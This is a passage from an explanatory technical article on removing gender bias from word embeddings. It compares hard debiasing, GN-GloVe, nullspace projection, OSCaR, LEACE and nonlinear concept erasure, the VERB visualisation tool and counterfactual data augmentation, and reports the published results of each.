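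The formula puts the two words on opposite sides of zero even if they started on the same side. This matters for "male" and "female", which both lean female in the Google News embedding. Without this centring, they would end up with the same vector.

After these steps, every neutral word is equally similar to both members of an equalised pair. Some useful differences also disappear. For example, a program that predicts text should give "to grandfather a regulation" a higher probability than "to grandmother a regulation", but equalising removes the information it needs to do this.

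### Softening the change

Bolukbasi and colleagues also designed a soft version, which trades some of the bias reduction for keeping more of the original embedding. It applies the same linear transformation, T, to every vector and chooses T to minimise

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖².

W contains all the word vectors, N the neutral ones and B the gender direction. The first term grows when the inner products between pairs of word vectors change, so minimising it preserves the existing similarities. The second grows when neutral words have a component along the gender direction. The user sets the balance between the two terms with λ. A very large λ gives the same result as neutralising, and a small one leaves the embedding almost unchanged. With λ set to 0.2 in the paper, the soft version was less effective than the hard one at removing stereotypes.

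### Which words keep their gender

Hard debiasing needs a list of gendered words to leave unchanged. Bolukbasi and colleagues began with the 26,377 words of their reduced vocabulary and picked out those whose dictionary definitions contained terms such as "female" or "husband". They then checked these by hand, because a definition can mention gender when the word itself isn't gendered, as with "mating", which involves a male and a female. They treated a word as neutral when in doubt, and ended up with 218 gendered words.

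The full Google News file was too large to check this way, so the researchers trained a linear classifier to separate gendered from neutral words in the smaller vocabulary. They then used it to label the remaining entries, which brought the list to 6,449 words.

The classifier was more than 99% accurate in tests, but labelling every word as neutral would have been 99.2% accurate. The classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed words and false alarms, was only 0.63. When the researchers gave gendered and neutral words equal weight as groups, its accuracy was 95%.

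Ethayarajh and colleagues found "wolf_cub" and "Au_Lait" on the extended list. When they used the list to debias a skip-gram embedding of Wikipedia, 80.0% of strongly gendered stereotyped analogies survived, but only 16.5% of appropriate ones did. An automatic rule worked better, preserving 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the stereotyped ones. The rule compares a word's position on two axes, one derived from pairs that are gendered by definition, such as man–woman, and the other from stereotyped pairs, such as doctor–midwife. It debiases a word only if the word lies further along the stereotype axis.

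Bolukbasi and colleagues had found about as many appropriate analogies after debiasing as before. The two studies used different embeddings and counted analogies differently, so it is hard to tell how much damage the list does in general. Its 218 hand-picked words include "maid", "diva", "ballerina" and "lion", which some teams would want to neutralise. Anyone using hard debiasing should at least read the list and adapt it to their product.

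### The first results

Crowd workers judged 150 she–he word pairs generated from the Google News embedding before debiasing and 150 generated afterwards. The share that most workers considered stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. After debiasing, the embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse".

The method almost guarantees the fall from 19% to 6%, so the result is less impressive than it looks. After equalising, the difference between "she" and "he" lies entirely along the gender direction. The difference between two neutralised words has no component in that direction, so a pair such as nurse–surgeon always scores zero. The program can therefore return only pairs that include at least one word from the list of exceptions. All nine pairs still judged stereotyped, including hostess–bartender, ballerina–dancer and maid–housekeeper, contain such a word.

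The embedding remained about as useful for ordinary purposes. Its scores on two word similarity benchmarks went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1, and its score on an analogy benchmark stayed at 57.0. Dev and Phillips found a larger loss in their GloVe embedding, where hard debiasing reduced a word similarity score from 0.637 to 0.537 and linear projection reduced it only to 0.627. But *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) reports almost no loss from hard debiasing in a GloVe experiment, so the larger drop may reflect how Dev and Phillips implemented the method.

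Bolukbasi and colleagues also rechecked the football–softball axis for indirect bias, the similarity between neutral words that comes from gender. After debiasing, "infielder", "major leaguer" and "investigator" replaced "receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress" among the five occupations furthest towards "softball". This is an improvement, although "bookkeeper" only dropped from second to fourth. The researchers called the results promising but did not measure indirect bias across the vocabulary.

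### A clean plot of an unchanged neighbourhood

The invented vectors show how a word can lose its gender component but keep its neighbours. The table gives their cosine similarities before and after hard debiasing. "He" and "she" are already symmetrical, so equalising doesn't move them.

| Words | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse and she | 0.744 | 0.410 |
| nurse and he | −0.024 | 0.410 |
| nurse and receptionist | 0.973 | 0.977 |
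| nurse and engineer | −0.280 | −0.064 |
| receptionist and engineer | −0.397 | −0.274 |

"Nurse" is now equally similar to "he" and "she", so its skew is zero. But it is slightly closer to "receptionist" than before and still far from "engineer".

Whether a plot shows this depends on which coordinates it uses. On coordinates 1 and 2, "nurse" and "engineer" are now at the same point, (0, 0.684). On coordinates 2 and 3, they are 1.46 apart, up from 1.28 before debiasing, because scaling the vectors back to length 1 widened the gap. A plot along the removed axis will always look unbiased, because debiasing puts every neutral word at zero on that axis. Such a plot confirms that the program ran correctly but does not show associations in the other dimensions.

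The third coordinate in this example represents the type of work, not gender. But the two occupations that used to lean female have high values on it, while "engineer" and "mechanic" have low values. Someone who knew only the third coordinate could therefore still sort all four occupations by their old gender skew.

### Keeping gender in one number during training

Zhao and colleagues tried to separate gender from the rest of the vector while training it. Their version of GloVe, called GN-GloVe (for "gender-neutral"), reserves the last number in each vector for gender. During training, the program minimises a sum of three terms:

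- GloVe's usual error, which makes the vectors fit the co-occurrence counts.
- A term that gets smaller as words that are male by definition and words that are female by definition move apart in the last number.
- A term that gets larger when the other numbers in a neutral word's vector have a component along the gender direction. The program estimates this direction again at the start of each pass through the data.

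A user who wants no gender information can then delete the last number. The method still needs lists of gendered words, which Zhao and colleagues took from dictionary definitions, but it doesn't need a classifier to extend them.

The average distance of occupations from zero on the he–she axis fell from 0.080 in ordinary GloVe to 0.052 in GN-GloVe. Hard debiasing reduced it further, to 0.019, but GN-GloVe was better for distinguishing pairs gendered by definition from stereotypes. One test was to find which of four word pairs best matched he–she. One pair was gendered by definition, such as waiter–waitress, one was a stereotype, such as doctor–nurse, and two were unrelated to gender. The definitional pair was the best match 97.7% of the time in GN-GloVe, compared with 84.1% in hard-debiased GloVe and 80.2% in the original.

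Most of those definitional pairs had also guided GN-GloVe's training. On 40 questions built from two pairs that had not, GN-GloVe scored 75%, the original GloVe 57.5% and hard-debiased GloVe 25%. Two pairs are a weak test of how well the method generalises.

### Recovering the old skew

Both methods treat a word's position on the gender direction as its bias. Gonen and Goldberg (*Lipstick on a Pig*, 2019) argued that this definition is too narrow, because most words remain nearly as similar to each other after debiasing as they were before. They tested how much of the original bias could still be recovered from the debiased vectors.

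They excluded words on each method's list of gendered words, such as "mother". They then recorded how far each remaining word leaned towards "he" or "she" in the original embedding, and ran several tests on the debiased vectors.

The clustering test used the 500 words that had leaned most strongly male before debiasing and the 500 that had leaned most strongly female. An algorithm called k-means divided these words into two groups by similarity, without using any information about which way each had leaned. It places two centres among the vectors, assigns each word to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its words, and repeats the last two steps. If debiasing had removed all trace of the old skew, about 50% of the words would have ended up in the group matching their original lean.

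The classification test used the 5,000 words with the strongest original leans, half in each direction. A classifier was trained on 1,000 of these words and tested on predicting the original lean of the other 4,000. Unlike the linear classifier used to extend the word list, this one could learn a curved boundary.

After debiasing, "nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg's third test therefore used a new measure of a word's bias, the percentage of its nearest neighbours that leaned male in the original embedding. They calculated how well this percentage correlated with each word's original position on the gender axis.

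| Test | Before hard debiasing | After hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the cluster matching their old lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Old leans the classifier predicted correctly | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation of neighbours with old position | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same correlation, for occupations | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

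Debiasing weakened all of these signals only slightly. GN-GloVe did better than hard debiasing in the clustering test and worse in the classification test, so neither method was clearly better at hiding the old skew.

Gonen and Goldberg also drew t-SNE maps of the 1,000 words before and after each method. Before debiasing, male-leaning and female-leaning words form two separate groups. Afterwards, the groups are more spread out but still easy to tell apart. t-SNE can exaggerate clusters, so the maps alone would be weak evidence, but the clustering and classification results support the same conclusion.

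A practitioner can make the same comparison by colouring each word according to its position along the group direction in the original embedding. This requires a copy of the original vectors, because in the debiased file every neutral word has the same position along that direction and would get the same colour.

Finally, Gonen and Goldberg repeated three WEAT tests with male and female first names. After hard debiasing, names were still significantly associated with careers and family (p reported as 0), maths and the arts (p = 0.00016), and science and the arts (p = 0.047). All three associations were also significant in GN-GloVe. The paper doesn't report effect sizes, so these results don't show how strong the remaining associations were.

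Smaller studies have found similar results. Kenna (2021), in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, trained word2vec on a single book, *Metamorphosis*. Subtracting the he–she direction reduced the match between clusters and the words' original gender leanings from 99.4% to 88.9%. A later method that retrains the vectors reduced it to 66%. Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis (2020), in *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings*, adapted the clustering test to Dutch and concluded that stereotyped words can stay grouped together after debiasing. They had to replace "she" with "vrouw" (woman) because the Dutch "zij" also means "they".

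### Why removing the direction is not enough

Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's association with gender but "does not determine it". For example, "nurse" leaned towards "she" partly because it shares many contexts with other words that also occur near "she". Subtracting the gender component from the vector for "nurse" removes the lean but leaves most of the information about those shared contexts.

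A proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues helps explain this. It shows that, under certain conditions, projection gives the same vectors as training on a corpus that treats the two words in each chosen pair identically. In that corpus, "nurse" would be associated equally with "man" and "woman", but it could still occur near "midwife" and "matron", because the proof covers only the chosen pairs. An embedding with no skew between "man" and "woman" could even be skewed between "policeman" and "policewoman".

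The conditions are also stricter than normal practice. The embedding must reproduce its co-occurrence statistics perfectly, the vectors must not be rescaled to length 1 before debiasing, and debiasing must remove every direction defined by the pairs, not just the main one.

Removing more directions does not reliably solve the problem, and it damages the embeddings further. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, removed gender directions one after another from GloVe, word2vec and FastText embeddings. The first removal brought the average position of neutral words on the gender axis close to zero in all three. WEAT scores changed more slowly and sometimes rose after later removals. These removals also moved the vectors further from their original positions, and words generally kept fewer of their original neighbours.

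More elaborate versions of projection have not solved the problem either. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) reports that a nonlinear version of the Bolukbasi method, tested by Vargas and Cotterell in 2020, did no better than the linear one. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that gender could still be predicted from GloVe vectors with 96.3% accuracy after they were treated with LEACE, a newer linear method.

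But recovering the old skew doesn't prove that everything left is a stereotype. The most strongly female words in the Google News embedding included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most strongly male words included "rookie" and "training_camp". A program could separate many of these because clothing and sport are different subjects, and most users would want an embedding to keep that difference. Similarly, removing gender slightly increased the similarity between the invented vectors for "nurse" and "receptionist", so gender wasn't what made them similar.

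A harmless similarity can still serve as a clue to gender. Gonen and Goldberg give the example of a classifier trained on biased hiring decisions, which could learn to favour words common on men's résumés without using "he", "she" or the gender direction. Removing every such clue would also remove a lot of information about people's work. The surviving clusters are therefore good evidence that a debiased embedding still contains gender information, but they don't measure how much harm the embedding will do.

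### What hard debiasing still achieves

Hard debiasing works best when an application directly compares neutral words with equalised gendered words. If the application chooses between "he" and "she" by checking which is closer to "engineer", equalising the pronouns and neutralising "engineer" produces a tie. The application then has to use other evidence or offer both pronouns.

Debiasing can also help in a more complicated system. Zhao and colleagues trained a program to work out whom a pronoun refers to, using different vectors. They tested it on sentences such as "The CEO raised the salary of the receptionist because he is generous", and on versions with the opposite pronoun. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, later ran a similar comparison. The table shows how many points higher the program's F1 score was on sentences that fitted the stereotype:

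| Vectors | Gap in Zhao and colleagues | Gap in Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 30.2 | 29.0 |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | 15.7 | 19.7 |
| GN-GloVe | 20.5 | 12.0 |
| GN-GloVe without its gender number | 16.1 | 10.2 |

The studies differ on which method works better, but both methods narrowed the gap substantially in each. Accuracy on a standard test of the same task barely changed. GN-GloVe therefore made this application fairer, even though a classifier could still recover the old skew from its vectors almost perfectly.

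Projection also helped in a test of whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (2019) found that removing the he–she direction from GloVe raised several measures of neutral answers by 25% to 160%. Removing a random direction changed them by at most 6%. The system's accuracy on ordinary sentences rose slightly, from 86.98% to 87.20%.

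For other applications, hard debiasing can make the bias worse. In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) trained classifiers to identify people's occupations from nearly 400,000 online biographies. For each of 28 occupations, they measured the gap between the share of women and the share of men whom the classifier identified correctly. The average gap rose from 9.1 percentage points with ordinary GloVe vectors to 11.9 with hard-debiased ones.

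The cause seems to be that hard debiasing removes gender associations from neutral words but keeps them in words like "she" and "her". About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and their small, inconsistent associations normally obscure the gender signal from the pronouns. Removing those associations makes the person's gender easier to detect. Prost and colleagues could predict gender from the classifier's internal vectors with 88% accuracy after hard debiasing, compared with 86% before.

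Neutralising every word, with no exceptions, and then equalising the gendered pairs gave a better result. "He" and "she" ended up with the same vector, the gap fell to 6.9 points, and accuracy at identifying occupations barely changed, from 81.8% to 81.7%. Deleting the gendered words from the biographies narrowed the gap by about the same amount but reduced accuracy to 80.4%.

This improvement required both steps. Projecting every word without equalising the pairs increased the gap to 10.3 points, while equalising without projecting reduced it to 8.0. Prost and colleagues suggest that projection alone left too much gender information in the pronouns and other explicitly gendered words, because "he" and "she" also differ outside the gender direction.

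## Comparing debiasing methods step by step in one view

The Embedding Projector and WordBias display vectors but can't debias them. VERB, a free web tool, lets a user debias an embedding and watch the words move. Rathore and colleagues released it in 2021 and described it more fully in a 2023 journal article. Two members of the team had helped invent some of its debiasing methods.

### Watching the words move

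VERB comes with 50-dimensional GloVe vectors for 100,000 common words, and users can load their own. A session goes like this:

1. The user types seed words for a concept such as gender and chooses how to turn them into a direction.
2. The user chooses a debiasing method and a few words to watch, such as "nurse" and "engineer". The watched words do not affect the calculation.
3. VERB plots the words with PCA, then rotates the view until the gender direction lies along the horizontal axis. The vectors have not changed yet.
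4. VERB applies the method one step at a time and animates the words' movements.
5. It draws a new PCA plot of the changed vectors.

Clicking on a word lists its nearest neighbours in the full embedding before and after debiasing. Pointing at it shows its position on the gender direction before and after. The user can then export the debiased vectors.

VERB uses only linear views because the debiasing methods work with straight lines and flat planes. A t-SNE or UMAP map would bend these, and words might seem to move for reasons unrelated to debiasing. With gender on the horizontal axis, each word's left-right position is its exact gender score. If the gender direction pointed partly out of the screen, the differences between words' scores would look smaller than they are.

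In this view, linear projection moves every word onto one vertical line. The final PCA plot spreads the words out again, which can reveal any remaining bias. In one example, "receptionist" and "homemaker" are still close together after hard debiasing, as are "lawyer" and "engineer". The plot shows only two dimensions, so the neighbour lists are a better check.

VERB can't show two methods side by side. To compare them, a user has to run one after the other or export both sets of vectors and compare them elsewhere. The tool can display 10,000 words, but Rathore and colleagues recommend a few dozen.

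### Four ways to find a direction

| Method | Seed words needed | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | One list, such as man, woman, brother, sister, he, she | The one along which these words vary most |
| Paired PCA | Pairs, such as man–woman and he–she | The one that the differences within pairs have most in common |
| Two means | Two lists of any length | From the average of one list to the average of the other |
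| Classifier boundary | Two lists of any length | Perpendicular to the flat boundary that best separates the lists |

PCA on a single list is risky because the words aren't labelled as male or female. If the pronouns differ from the family words more than the male words differ from the female ones, the main direction will separate pronouns from family words. Paired PCA reduces this problem, since subtracting "brother" from "sister" cancels much of what they share. But it needs natural pairs, which first names don't have.

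The choice of seed words can matter more than the choice of method. Suppose one list contains the invented vectors for "nurse" and "receptionist" and the other contains those for "engineer" and "mechanic". Two means gives the direction (−0.50, 0, 0.86) and a classifier gives (−0.6, 0, 0.8), which are only about 7 degrees apart. The direction from "he" to "she" is (−1, 0, 0), at least 53 degrees from both, because the directions based on occupations include the type of work as well as gender.

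### Removing one direction after another

Iterative nullspace projection is a response to the finding that a classifier can still recover words' old gender leanings after hard debiasing. Gonen and Goldberg, who reported that finding, helped to develop it. The method, introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), works as follows:

1. It selects the words that lean furthest towards "he" and towards "she".
2. It trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups.
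3. It removes the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary from every word in the embedding.
4. It trains a new classifier on the changed vectors. If this one still does better than chance, the method removes its direction too, and repeats.

One round is rarely enough, because several directions can each partly predict the group. Rathore and colleagues report that the inventors' code runs 35 rounds. A small VERB example with 23 gendered words stops after two rounds.

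Two rounds are also enough for the invented vectors, if the classifier has to separate "nurse" and "receptionist" from "engineer" and "mechanic":

| Word | Original | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.48, 0.6, 0.64) | (0, 0.6, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0) |
| receptionist | (−0.36, 0.48, 0.8) | (0.15, 0.48, 0.12) | (0, 0.48, 0) |
| engineer | (0.48, 0.6, −0.64) | (0, 0.6, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0) |
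| mechanic | (0.36, 0.48, −0.8) | (−0.15, 0.48, −0.12) | (0, 0.48, 0) |
| he | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0.51, 0.6, 0.38) | (0, 0.6, 0) |
| she | (−0.8, 0.6, 0) | (−0.51, 0.6, −0.38) | (0, 0.6, 0) |

After the first round, "nurse" and "engineer" are identical, but "receptionist" and "mechanic" still differ, so a new classifier can get three of the four occupations right. After the second round, no classifier can do better than chance, but "nurse", "engineer", "he" and "she" all have the same vector. The method has removed the type of work along with gender because the two were correlated in these words.

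The damage is less extreme in a real embedding, where removing 35 directions from 300 leaves 265. Still, *Shielded Representations* (2023) warns that each projection shortens the vectors, and that enough projections would shrink them to zero.

Most of the 35 rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared them with a single projection along the line between the two groups' averages. The single projection stopped linear classifiers from recovering gender about as well, and it changed the neighbours of randomly chosen words less. The 35 rounds produced better WEAT scores, but the paper expresses doubt that they removed subtler bias, partly because most of their effects came after linear classifiers could no longer recover gender.

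### Turning two concepts apart

People may want "grandfather" to stay male even if they want "engineer" to be neutral. Linear projection, whether applied once or repeatedly, removes gender from both. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020) calls methods based on linear projection "too aggressive" because they also erase valuable information. It proposes OSCaR (Orthogonal Subspace Correction and Rectification), which removes the association between two concepts while keeping the concepts themselves.

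The user supplies seed words for each concept, such as gender and occupation. Let v₁ be the gender direction and v₂ the occupation direction, both of length 1. As *OSCaR* (2020) explains, the method finds the direction in their shared plane that is at right angles to gender:

v₂′ = (v₂ − (v₁ · v₂)v₁) / ‖v₂ − (v₁ · v₂)v₁‖.

It then rotates v₂ to v₂′. Other words rotate in the same plane by different amounts. A word near the gender direction hardly moves, while one near the occupation direction rotates about as far as v₂. In a 300-dimensional embedding, each word's components in the other 298 dimensions stay the same.

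In the invented example, let the occupation direction run from "engineer" to "nurse". It is 53 degrees from the gender direction, so OSCaR turns it by 37 degrees. "Nurse" becomes (0, 0.6, 0.8) and "engineer" becomes (0, 0.6, −0.8), while "he" and "she" stay where they were. The table compares the resulting cosine similarities with those from the other methods:

| Words | Original | Linear projection | Hard debiasing | Nullspace projection, two rounds | OSCaR |
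|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse and she | 0.744 | 0.684 | 0.410 | 1 | 0.360 |
| nurse and he | −0.024 | 0.684 | 0.410 | 1 | 0.360 |
| he and she | −0.280 | 1 | −0.280 | 1 | −0.280 |
| nurse and engineer | −0.280 | −0.064 | −0.064 | 1 | −0.280 |

All four methods remove the skew of "nurse", but only OSCaR preserves both the distance between "he" and "she" and the distance between the two occupations. In a VERB demonstration with real vectors, "grandpa" and "grandma" still differ in gender, and "programmer" stays near the other technical jobs.

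OSCaR makes gender and occupation independent overall, but individual occupations can still lean towards "he" or "she". "Receptionist" needs to turn only 24 degrees to lose its lean towards "she", so if it turned nearly as far as "nurse", it would lean towards "he". OSCaR also leaves the clusters of occupations intact, so a classifier could still recover which jobs used to lean female. And the user has to name both concepts, so correcting occupations may do little for other stereotypes, such as those about intelligence.

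### Scores that improve because the method aims at them

Rathore and colleagues also developed a new way to find a gender direction. It starts with the average of a list of male names and the average of a list of female names. It then moves each average towards one name after another, each time by the amount that most reduces the WEAT score after linear projection.

They compared this iterative method with three of the standard ones, removing each direction once by linear projection. They used three tests:

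- WEAT, with adjectives such as "strong" and "intelligent" against others such as "beautiful" and "shy".
- The Embedding Coherence Test, which ranks occupations by their similarity to the average male word, ranks them again for the average female word, and calculates the correlation between the two orders.
- The inference test mentioned earlier, which pairs a sentence about, for example, a doctor with the same sentence about a man or a woman. The right answer is always "neutral".

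| Direction found by | WEAT (ideal 0) | Coherence (ideal 1) | Share of neutral answers (ideal 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 1.587 | 0.773 | 0.297 |
| PCA | 1.170 | 0.905 | 0.346 |
| Two means | 1.102 | 0.912 | 0.379 |
| Classifier boundary | 0.951 | 0.872 | 0.383 |
| Iterative method | 0.902 | 0.966 | 0.386 |

The iterative method did best on every test, but its advantage was largest on the tests most like its training. It was trained to minimise WEAT scores for occupations, so a lower WEAT score for adjectives is encouraging but is not independent evidence. The coherence test also overlaps with the training because it uses occupations.

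On the inference test, the most independent of the three, the iterative method beat the classifier boundary by only 0.003 and two means by 0.007. Rathore and colleagues give no margins of error, so these differences could be noise. With the best debiasing, the system still got 61% of the sentence pairs wrong, down from 70%. Some of those errors may be unrelated to gender, since the system can also misjudge ordinary sentences.

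To avoid overfitting, where a method fits its test words but doesn't work on others, Rathore and colleagues found the directions using first names and kept the gendered words in the tests separate. They point out that two means would have scored a perfect 1 for coherence if it had used the test's own gendered words. Removing the line between two averages makes the averages identical, so both must rank the occupations in the same order. The perfect score therefore wouldn't show whether the method works on other words.

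A VERB user can easily test a debiasing method on the same words used as seeds, because the tool's default WEAT test includes "he", "she", "man" and "woman", which are also natural choices for seed words. Trying different settings until the score falls is a manual way of tuning the method to the test. It is safer to set some words aside before starting and to make the final comparison with a different kind of test, preferably in the application that will use the embeddings.

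### Moving words by hand

The Word Embedding Navigator gives the user more direct control. *Teaching AI when to care about gender* (Powell, Sentz and colleagues, 2022) describes this web tool, which lets the user search an embedding and plot the results. The user can also pull one word towards a list, or pull a whole set of words closer together, and see the new similarities immediately.

They tested it on four word2vec embeddings of *New York Times* articles. In one experiment, they brought "science" closer to "she", "her" and "hers". In another, they searched for the neighbours of "mary" and brought the female names they found closer to "science" and "scientist". The table shows WEAT effect sizes for science, the arts and gender:

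| Articles from | Original | Pronouns moved | Names moved | Hard debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–1991 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 1992–1996 | 1.03 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| 1997–2001 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| 2002–2006 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Moving the names worked slightly better than hard debiasing for the earliest articles and clearly better for the latest, while hard debiasing worked better for the two periods in between. But the pronoun experiment moved words that are in the standard WEAT lists, so the score was almost bound to improve, and a word like "physics" could still have kept its old gender association. Pulling words together also creates new associations instead of removing old ones, and could make "Mary" closer to "science" than "John" is.

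Powell and colleagues warn that users may replace one stereotype with one of their own, and suggest involving several people. They don't expect the tool to scale to correcting large embeddings. It may suit a library or archive that knows its collection well and wants to fix a few specific words. The tool records every change, but users could not yet undo changes when Powell and colleagues described it.

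Programmers may prefer whatlies, an open-source Python toolkit from the chatbot company Rasa. *Visualise Word-Embeddings with Whatlies* (Warmerdam, 2020) shows words plotted along chosen axes and an attempt to remove gender bias. The toolkit has a short notation for adding, subtracting and projecting vectors, so a user can write out a debiasing step and plot the result. *Going Beyond T-SNE* (Warmerdam, Kober and Tatman, 2020) lists support for a range of models, including transformers, whereas VERB's debiasing is for static embeddings. VERB requires no code and explains each step, so it is better for learning how the methods work.

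### Erasing gender with one calculation

Later research calls the removal of a concept from vectors "concept erasure". LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), from 2023, replaces the repeated rounds of nullspace projection with a single formula. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, write it as

x′ = x − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (x − μ),

where μ is the average vector and Σ describes how the vectors vary. Multiplying by Σ^−½ rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. P picks out the one direction in which the averages of the two groups differ, and Σ^½ reverses the rescaling.

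After this subtraction, the two groups have the same average vector. On the data used to fit the formula, no linear classifier can then predict the group better than a constant guess. Among linear methods with this guarantee, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the vectors.

Two groups can have the same average and still be distinguishable. Suppose every female-leaning word is at 0 on some line, while half the male-leaning words are at −1 and half are at 1. Both groups average zero, but the rule "words near zero are female-leaning" separates them perfectly. A nonlinear classifier can learn such a rule, so it may still recover gender after LEACE.

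Gender can also remain visible within each occupation. Imagine 100 biographies of women, 80 of them nurses and 20 engineers, and 100 of men, 20 of them nurses and 80 engineers. Suppose that their vectors have these positions on one line after erasure:

| | Nurses | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Men | 0 | 1.0 |

The average is 0.8 for both women and men, so the overall check shows no difference. But anyone who knows a person's occupation can tell their gender, since every woman scores 0.6 higher than the men in the same job. He et al. prove that when gender and occupation are associated, no method can hide gender from linear classifiers both overall and within each occupation while keeping a linear signal of occupation. Their experiments used images, and traces of the erased attribute remained within groups for all four models they tested on photographs of faces. A company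 that ranks nurses should therefore test for gender among nurses, not only across all applicants.

### How much can newer methods remove?

Newer methods try to make the groups' whole distributions match, not just their averages. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* introduces one called LEOPARD, which searches for a set of dimensions in which the groups overlap and discards the rest. It works best when LEACE has removed the linear differences beforehand. The table shows its results on GloVe word vectors, along with those of two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM:

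| Vectors | Gender lean recovered (chance 50%) | Neighbours kept (chance 0.50) | Match with human similarity ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| FaRM | 52.7% | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| KRaM | 53.7% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 51.8% | 0.76 | 0.64 |

The classifier did barely better than chance, a much stronger result than hard debiasing achieved in Gonen and Goldberg's similar test. But all three methods made the vectors worse at capturing similarity in meaning.

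A debiasing method that works against one classifier may fail against others. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) used several nonlinear classifiers to try to recover gender or race from the vectors of whole texts, and reported the most successful. After debiasing with the best of the earlier methods, this classifier was still right 8 to 14 percentage points more often than chance. The paper's own method, Obliviator, brought the classifier's accuracy close to chance by gradually reducing every kind of statistical dependence it could detect. This usually made the vectors less useful, though the loss was smaller with newer language models than with BERT.

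Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduced this loss of useful information further. They train one network to compress each vector and another to rebuild the original from the compressed version plus the person's gender. Because the second network receives the gender separately, the compressed vector doesn't need to contain it, and a penalty during training discourages the first network from including it. On BERT vectors of biographies, accuracy at predicting gender fell to about 56%, roughly chance, while a classifier could still identify the person's occupation 74% of the time. With Obliviator, occupation accuracy was 56% to 61% at the same level of gender accuracy.

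Simai and colleagues prove that their method would work perfectly under ideal conditions, one of which is that gender is independent of everything worth keeping. Occupations don't meet this condition, since knowing that someone is a nurse is a clue to their gender.

VERB's linear views can't show whether a nonlinear classifier could still detect gender. Akbari and colleagues trained a classifier to detect it in the erased vectors and plotted the representations the classifier had learned. After erasure with earlier nonlinear methods, men and women within the same profession still formed distinguishable groups. After erasure with Obliviator, those groups overlapped, while the professions stayed separate.

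## Acting on the data, the model, the application or the interface

A team that finds an unwanted skew has alternatives to editing the finished vectors. It can change the corpus before training, train the model further, change how the application uses the vectors, or change what users see. Changing the interface is usually cheaper than changing the corpus and retraining, but it helps only one product, whereas a corpus change affects every product built on it.

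### Swapping gendered words in the corpus

*Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) introduced counterfactual data augmentation, which balances a corpus by adding a mirrored copy:

1. Someone lists pairs of gendered words, such as he–she, actor–actress and king–queen.
2. A program copies the corpus and replaces each listed word in the copy with its partner.
3. The embedding trains on the original and the copy together.

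One way to change the data is to add a copy of the text with the gendered words swapped, so that "The woman cleaned the kitchen" also appears as "The man cleaned the kitchen". If "nurse" occurs near "she" 90 times and near "he" 10 times in the original text, both counts become 100 in the combined text. The copy also evens out the counts for "midwife" and every other word.

Pronouns complicate the swap because "her" can become "him" or "his". "Her teacher was proud of her" should become "his teacher was proud of him", so a more careful version checks each word's part of speech. It also leaves gendered words alone when they refer to a named person, so that "Queen Elizabeth" doesn't become "King Elizabeth".

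Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) point out in *It's All in the Name* that this exception can strengthen a stereotype. If a text about Tom continues "He is a successful and powerful executive", the copy is identical to the original, so "he" occurs near "executive" twice. They therefore swapped names too, pairing 2,500 male first names with 2,500 female ones that were about equally common and equally specific to one gender. Software for recognising names helped them distinguish Rose the person from the flower.

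To avoid doubling the corpus, the program gives each document a one-half chance of having all its listed words swapped, so the 90 and 10 in the example become roughly 50 and 50.

On a news corpus, this reduced the WEAT effect size for maths, the arts and gender from 1.32 to −0.19, but for careers and family only from 1.74 to 1.45. On Wikipedia, the maths and arts score was still 1.05, down from 1.64. Hard debiasing did slightly better on most of these tests, but swapping was better in two other ways:

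- **Clusters.** A measure of how well clusters of words matched their old gender leanings fell by 58% on the news corpus and 39% on Wikipedia, which suggests that swapping weakened the indirect links that survive when a team removes a gender direction. This worked only when the program swapped names as well as gendered words. Hall Maudslay and colleagues clustered the points on a t-SNE map, which may have distorted these figures.
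- **Legitimate gender.** On analogies such as boy–girl and nephew–niece, the best version of hard debiasing made errors 27.1% of the time on the news corpus, compared with 9.3% for the original embedding. Swapping did slightly better than the original.

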